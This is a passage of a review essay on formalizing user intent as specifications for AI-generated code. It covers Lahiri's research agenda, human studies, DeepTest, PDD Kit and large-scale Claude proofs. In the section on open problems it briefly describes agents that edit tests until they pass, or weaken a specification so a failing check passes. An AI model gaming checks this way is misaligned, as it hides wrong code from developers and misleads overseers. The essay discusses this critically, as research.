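The notations have to differ because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. One exercise is to find the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a correct specification five times, but eight attempts shared an error that made −1 acceptable for every list, so a majority vote would pick the error. Dai and colleagues cut the model's early drafts into fragments and build two notations from them, so that the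 same specification has a different structure in each and the model cannot copy its reasoning from one to the other.

Averaged over three model settings, 67% of the specifications that the system accepted for HumanEval+ exercises were correct, judged by reference outputs and wrong programs, compared with 58% for voting. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems, the figures were 58% and 44%. However, the system accepted a specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, in large part because the small models in the experiment produced a correct early draft for only 39% and 13% of the tasks. A third or more of the accepted specifications were still wrong, so agreement cannot replace a trusted test.

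Agreement between specifications in two notations cannot supply information that the request lacks, since a model may misread the request in the same way in both. Disagreement may be more useful to Lahiri's programme, because it can reveal a precise question to put to the user. In one exercise, the task is to check whether any rotation of a second word occurs inside the first. The task description doesn't cover an empty second word. For that case, eight of ten specifications in one notation gave the answer false, while all ten in the other gave true.

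### How well people judge specifications

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested whether people can judge assertions correctly. The assertions came from the earlier work on postconditions that Madeline Endres, a co-author of this paper, led with Lahiri. The 86 participants all knew Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each saw about ten short functions with their descriptions and decided whether an assertion matched the function's behaviour. The researchers told them to assume that the code was right.

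Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience with Python or with writing assertions made no detectable difference. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were more confident than with no explanation, but less accurate than with an exact one.

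The widest gap was on a function almost identical to SharedElements, which returns the sorted values that two lists share. Participants accepted the correct assertion 92% of the time but caught the incorrect one 10% of the time. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the incorrect assertion requires [1,1], but the right result is [1]. A single test with a repeated value would expose the error, so Lahiri's soundness check could catch what nearly all participants missed.

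"Correct" in this study means sound. The assertion that 92% accepted requires every returned value to be in both lists but doesn't require every shared value to be returned, which is the same gap as in the SharedElements specification. Participants rated completeness separately, and Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of it. But the correlation between those ratings and the share of bugs each assertion catches was only 0.18, which is weak support for relying on that sense.

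The study used assertions from older models. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would not necessarily be easier to spot. The participants were also judging other people's functions, whereas Lahiri's user knows what he or she wants. But the participants had a full description and working code, which a user who has stopped reading code would not have.

Lahiri can reply that he wants to ask users about concrete examples, which are easier to judge than general assertions. Swamy and Lahiri similarly say their small tests "can be easier to review" than large, abstract specifications, but they offer no measurements. The best available evidence is the TiCoder study, in which people who judged two examples went on to evaluate code much more accurately than people given none, though half of those who had to supply an output for one exercise got it wrong. The study did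 not compare examples with assertions.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these developers decided that an assertion was wrong, they worked through a failing example, usually to confirm an existing suspicion. So people do use examples to judge assertions, but they may need a reason to look for one. Lahiri's completeness check could prompt them, because every mutant that a specification wrongly accepts is a concrete example to show the user. Someone who sees nothing wrong with `==>` may still notice that [4] is missing a 5. None of these studies tested whether showing users such examples helps them notice errors.

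## The research agenda and how others have responded

Lahiri's position paper lists seven open problems in extending his early results to everyday software, and presents them as a research agenda for the next decade. It gives each problem about a paragraph and sets no targets, so it is hard to say what would count as solving one.

### The seven open problems

**Real systems.** Postconditions suit a function that takes a list and returns a list. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for an asynchronous event handler, which is code that runs when, say, a message arrives and may start work that finishes much later. Even simple conditions can fail when several things happen at once. A withdrawal of £20 should leave the balance £20 lower, but if a withdrawal of £30 runs at the same time, the balance may end up £50 lower even though both are correct. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post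 for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) list some of the choices an engineer faces before proving anything about a queue that several processes share: whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out, and which operations count as indivisible. Someone who asked an AI model for a queue probably has no opinion on most of these.

Most programming changes existing software, so the user's intent also includes what should stay the same, which the request rarely mentions. Suppose a shop charges £4 for domestic delivery and £15 for delivery abroad, and the manager asks an agent to "make delivery free for orders over £50". An existing test expects delivery of a £60 domestic order to cost £4, which the request clearly overrides. Another test expects delivery of a £60 order to France to cost £15. Read literally, the request overrides that too, but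 the manager may have been thinking only of domestic orders. A tool would have to work out which old specifications still hold, which ones the request replaces and which ones it should ask about. An agent that edits the tests until they pass makes the same decisions without telling anyone.

The new specification also has to fit with those of other components, a requirement Lahiri calls compositionality. If the refund code has a precondition that the delivery charge is above zero, free delivery will violate it, even though refunds aren't part of the request.

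Changes to existing code, however, can be checked against a working program, which new code lacks. A request to "add caching", or store results for reuse, should leave the results as they were, so the old program is already a nearly complete specification, though the user still has to say how out of date a stored result may be. Lahiri groups translation between programming languages, such as from C to Rust, with these changes. The old program is a good guide there too, except that it may contain bugs nobody wants to keep. He cites SpecTra as progress, a 2024 system that improved translations by first generating specifications from the source code. But he describes those specifications as informal, so the result is better evidence for writing intent down than for formalizing it.

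TiCoder chooses what to ask by comparing many candidate programs, which Lahiri says requires a lot of computation for large blocks of code. For example, a feature with ten independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has 1,024 possible versions, so a sample of 100 programs covers less than a tenth of them. A tool that could find the ambiguities without generating the programs would need only ten questions to resolve them.

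Lahiri also wants to rank specifications by how many bugs they would prevent, whereas TiCoder picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly. For example, among 100 candidate programs for handling refunds, 40 might list the refunds newest first and 60 oldest first, while five allow a refund larger than the original payment. TiCoder would score the question about order 40/60, or 0.67, and the question about overpayment 5/95, or 0.05, so it would ask about order first. If an overpayment does 100 times as much damage as the wrong order, and the shares approximate the chance of each mistake, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for overpayment and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for order. A better ranking therefore needs an estimate of how much damage each mistake would do, which the code seldom contains. Neither ranking helps when every candidate shares the same misreading, because the candidates then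 don't differ on that point.

Three of the problems (metrics, logic and interaction) involve difficulties that the experiments on checking specifications had already exposed. For validation metrics, Lahiri proposes combining tests and mutants with user feedback and cross-checks between code, comments and formal annotations. As with VeriSpecGen, cross-checks help less if one agent wrote all three.

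Statements in rich logics are hard for models to write and for verifiers to evaluate, and they can go wrong in unusual ways. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean. A model had to formalize a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

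For human-AI interaction, Lahiri proposes explanations in ordinary language, templates, and suggestions with a realistic level of confidence. Explanations can be risky, however, because Kaufman and Murali found that people became more confident when an explanation left out a condition.

Lahiri wants specifications to appear when somebody requests a change, when colleagues review the code, and in the automated checks that run as software is updated. Agents would keep discovering specifications and validating them against changing requirements. The source of those specifications matters because an agent that derives them from the code would, like Daikon, record a bug as intended behavior and then flag its repair as a violation.

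Somebody also needs the authority to settle conflicts between code and specification. An agent that may edit both can make a failing check pass by weakening the specification, and Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to do so. A team could require human approval for every change to a specification, but people would then have a backlog of specifications to read instead of code.

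### DeepTest and PDD Kit

Two projects at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have tried ideas of this kind on working software. Lahiri is not an author of either, though the DeepTest team thanks him in its acknowledgements.

DeepTest, which Microsoft researchers described in May 2026, works on existing code. It uses requirements documents, comments, annotations and the code itself to infer what a program should do, which it expresses as contracts for individual functions and state machines for whole components. A state machine lists the conditions a component can be in and the events that move it from one to another. DeepTest then writes a test for each possible sequence of events, so it can reach bugs that appear only after several steps. This addresses part of the problem Lahiri describes with stateful systems.

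*DeepTest*, by Fakhoury, Chakraborty and colleagues, gives the most detail on MSQuic, Microsoft's 200,000-line implementation of the internet protocol QUIC. For the file that controls how fast MSQuic sends data, DeepTest generated 50 tests that run 99.41% of the lines. Of the tests, 23 check the code against published standards, seven check its interface contracts and 20 check internal invariants. The team reports thousands of new tests and dozens of bugs found and fixed across dozens of projects.

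Inferred intent helped find a bug in MSQuic that a tool looking for crashes would have missed, because nothing crashed. The QUIC standard requires a program to compare an identifier it receives during connection set-up with one it saw earlier, but MSQuic only checked that the identifier was present. In Servo, a web browser engine, DeepTest found that the code for storing cookies grouped sites by the last two parts of their address. That works for many domain names, but it puts the unrelated machines 192.168.0.1 and 10.0.0.1 into one group called "0.1", where either can push out the other's cookies.

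These are real bugs in real software, which most of Lahiri's own evidence lacks. The measurements are weaker evidence about intent. Line coverage shows that a test ran the code, and would be just as high if the test expected the wrong result. The team doesn't report a false alarm rate or what share of the inferred specifications developers judged correct. In the MSQuic case a published standard defined what the code should do, and in Servo another function already handled addresses properly. The team describes having developers vet and refine the inferred specifications as future work.

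*PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for proof-driven development (PDD) from GitHub Next (GitHub's research group) and Microsoft Research. An AI planner reads the existing code, asks the team questions and records the answers in a plain-language document, which two reviewers must approve. The planner turns as much of this document as it can into a Verus specification. Verus then checks a proof that the agent's code meets the specification, and tests cover the requirements the planner can't formalize. If parts of the specification contradict each other, the question goes back to the team. The project's diagram labels the exchange between team and planner "intent formalization", Lahiri's term, but he is not among the four listed team members.

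The design addresses several of the problems Lahiri raises, especially who may change a specification and when. It also accounts for the risk that a model writing its own specification will choose one that rules out almost nothing. Lavaee and colleagues call this "vibe verification" and consider a passing result against the wrong specification worse than none.

PDD Kit's own example shows how easily a formal specification can miss part of what a team wants. The team's requirement is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass. The natural translation is that if a token grants admin rights, its account belongs to an administrator. A program that never gives anyone an admin token satisfies that rule. The team probably also wants administrators to receive their tokens, and a good planner would ask about this. But PDD Kit promises that users need no background in formal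 methods, so many of them will be unable to check whether the Verus version matches the document they approved. Another model reviews the result for gaps, so the step Lahiri considers hardest is left partly to a model. The project's chart, which shows people spending more time on planning and much less on review, is illustrative and not based on measurements.

### Replies to Lahiri and views reached independently

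The most prominent direct response came from Miryung Kim, a computer scientist at UCLA, in a keynote at PLDI 2026, a leading programming languages conference. In *Happiness U-Curve*, Kim (2026) argued that validation is the new bottleneck now that code is easy to produce. She cited Lahiri's paper on a slide where she observed that AI now generates specifications too. She used the paper to pose the problem, then offered a different answer.

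Kim's answer is to collect properties that recur across many programs and turn them into skeletons, general statements with gaps to fill. One skeleton is for data that a program splits into groups, where a calculation on all the data should have some fixed relation to the combined results for the groups. The gaps can be filled to require that the total number of rows equal the sum of the group counts, or only that it be at least as large as the biggest group. Both properties are true, but the second is much weaker and would accept a total of 20 for groups of six and four rows.

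Her team tested the idea on 72 properties that people could prove about a model of a data-processing system. An AI agent proved 10 of them without skeletons and 26 with them, and the number of hallucinated proofs fell from 56 to 4. This is useful evidence for the templates on Lahiri's list, but it doesn't address the ambiguity he starts from, because these properties should hold for every user of such a system, whatever that user intended.

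The Computing Community Consortium, which sets out long-term directions for computing research in the United States, has used similar language. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum et al., 2026), its August report on a workshop about trustworthy software and AI, opens its recommendations with one headed "Bridging the Intent Gap", which calls for models that question users and for specifications formal enough to verify. None of the report's three references is to Lahiri's work, and the workshop took place in February, before his position paper appeared. He is not on the list of participants, but Clark Barrett of Stanford, who co-wrote the ClassInvGen and VeriStruct papers with him, spoke on the opening panel. The phrase is natural enough that the two groups may have chosen it separately.

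In their report, Burns and colleagues also go further than Lahiri by arguing that specifications should cover performance, availability and security, as well as what a program computes. A function can return [1,3,4] every time and still take an hour to run, but Lahiri hardly mentions performance or availability in his examples.

Others reached the central claim independently. Three months before the position paper, Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs much easier to produce and that the difficulty would then move to defining the specification. He argued that a model's tendency to make things up does little harm in a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again. Tolmach and Klaus reached the same conclusion from commercial practice in September 2026, but their employer sells formal verification and has some reason to stress the part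 that machines do badly.

Direct attention to Lahiri's paper has come mainly from researchers in programming languages and software engineering, and partly from his own employer. The Consortium's workshop is the best sign of wider interest, with participants from Intel, Argonne National Laboratory and the US defence research agency DARPA. They discussed the problem, but their report doesn't refer to his version of it.

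### Whether specifications are the bottleneck

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem tested on a large scale the idea that proofs are no longer the scarce part. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. The researchers turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude wrote proofs for the proof checker Rocq.

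According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The guarantee applies to 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

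Almost none of this required anyone to formalize a user's intent, because it is safe to assume that users don't want a library to corrupt its memory. Some intent was already in the code, in the assertions developers had written and the calls someone had chosen for each fuzz test, and the researchers could reuse it without asking anyone. The properties are general because they largely don't depend on what a particular user wants, so a function that returns [1,2,3,4] to a user who wanted [1,3,4] would still satisfy them.

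The project supports Lahiri's premise but weakens his conclusion. A model can now write 180 million lines of proof in weeks, so specifications are scarce by comparison. But a single kind of specification, applied 239 times, led to hundreds of repairs. For an organisation worried mainly about security, checking more software against such general properties may be a better use of effort than asking users what they meant.

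A crash in lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean, supports the same conclusion. According to a post on the blog kirancodes.me, a 156-byte file with a declared data size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had verified the code that reads the archive. A more faithful account of what users want from compression would not have helped, but trying to prove that the whole program never crashes would have exposed the problem.

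In other cases, a published standard already states what the code should do. Anthropic's team also used Claude to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the standard for its data format. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how engineers prove that new Rust code in SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, meets formal specifications derived from standards. Someone still has to translate the standard correctly, and 3DGen's mistakes show that this is not trivial, but anyone can check the translation against the published text.

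The bottleneck looks real for the remaining software, whose purpose is particular to its users. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, models wrote descriptions of real distributed systems that scored near 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. Kim describes a new authorization system in industry, where a tool for generating realistic inputs cut the effort of building the test engine by 75%, though engineers still wrote the roughly 80 strong checks by hand.

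### The case for asking in plain language

Even for that software, formal specifications may not be the best way to close the gap. A model that detects both readings of "remove duplicates" can ask which one the user meant, and a short answer settles it. Burns and colleagues put models that ask such questions first among their recommendations, though they also want formal specifications. The DeepTest researchers, who are sympathetic to Lahiri's aims, accept that some properties are hard to specify formally but easy to describe.

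Models can also look for violations of rules that nobody has written down. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers general properties of code and tests them. It found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, and people checked the findings extensively before reporting them. This is close to Lahiri's approach because the properties were executable, but the agent proposed them without interviewing a user. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find code that breaks its own implicit rules. The simplest worked best, which is a reason to doubt that more elaborate methods will always be worth the added complexity.

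Lahiri's best reply is that the model still has to follow the user's answer, and so does the next agent that edits the code a month later without having seen the conversation. TiCoder did better by running a test than by putting tests in the prompt, but that comparison used GPT-4, and current models probably follow instructions more reliably. Better models are less likely to remove the need for a lasting record. Once a user has said that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4], saving the answer as a test takes almost no effort, and every later version of the function has to pass it. The argument is weaker for a full logical contract, which takes more work to write and check. Using plain language also doesn't remove the problem of deciding which questions are worth the user's time.
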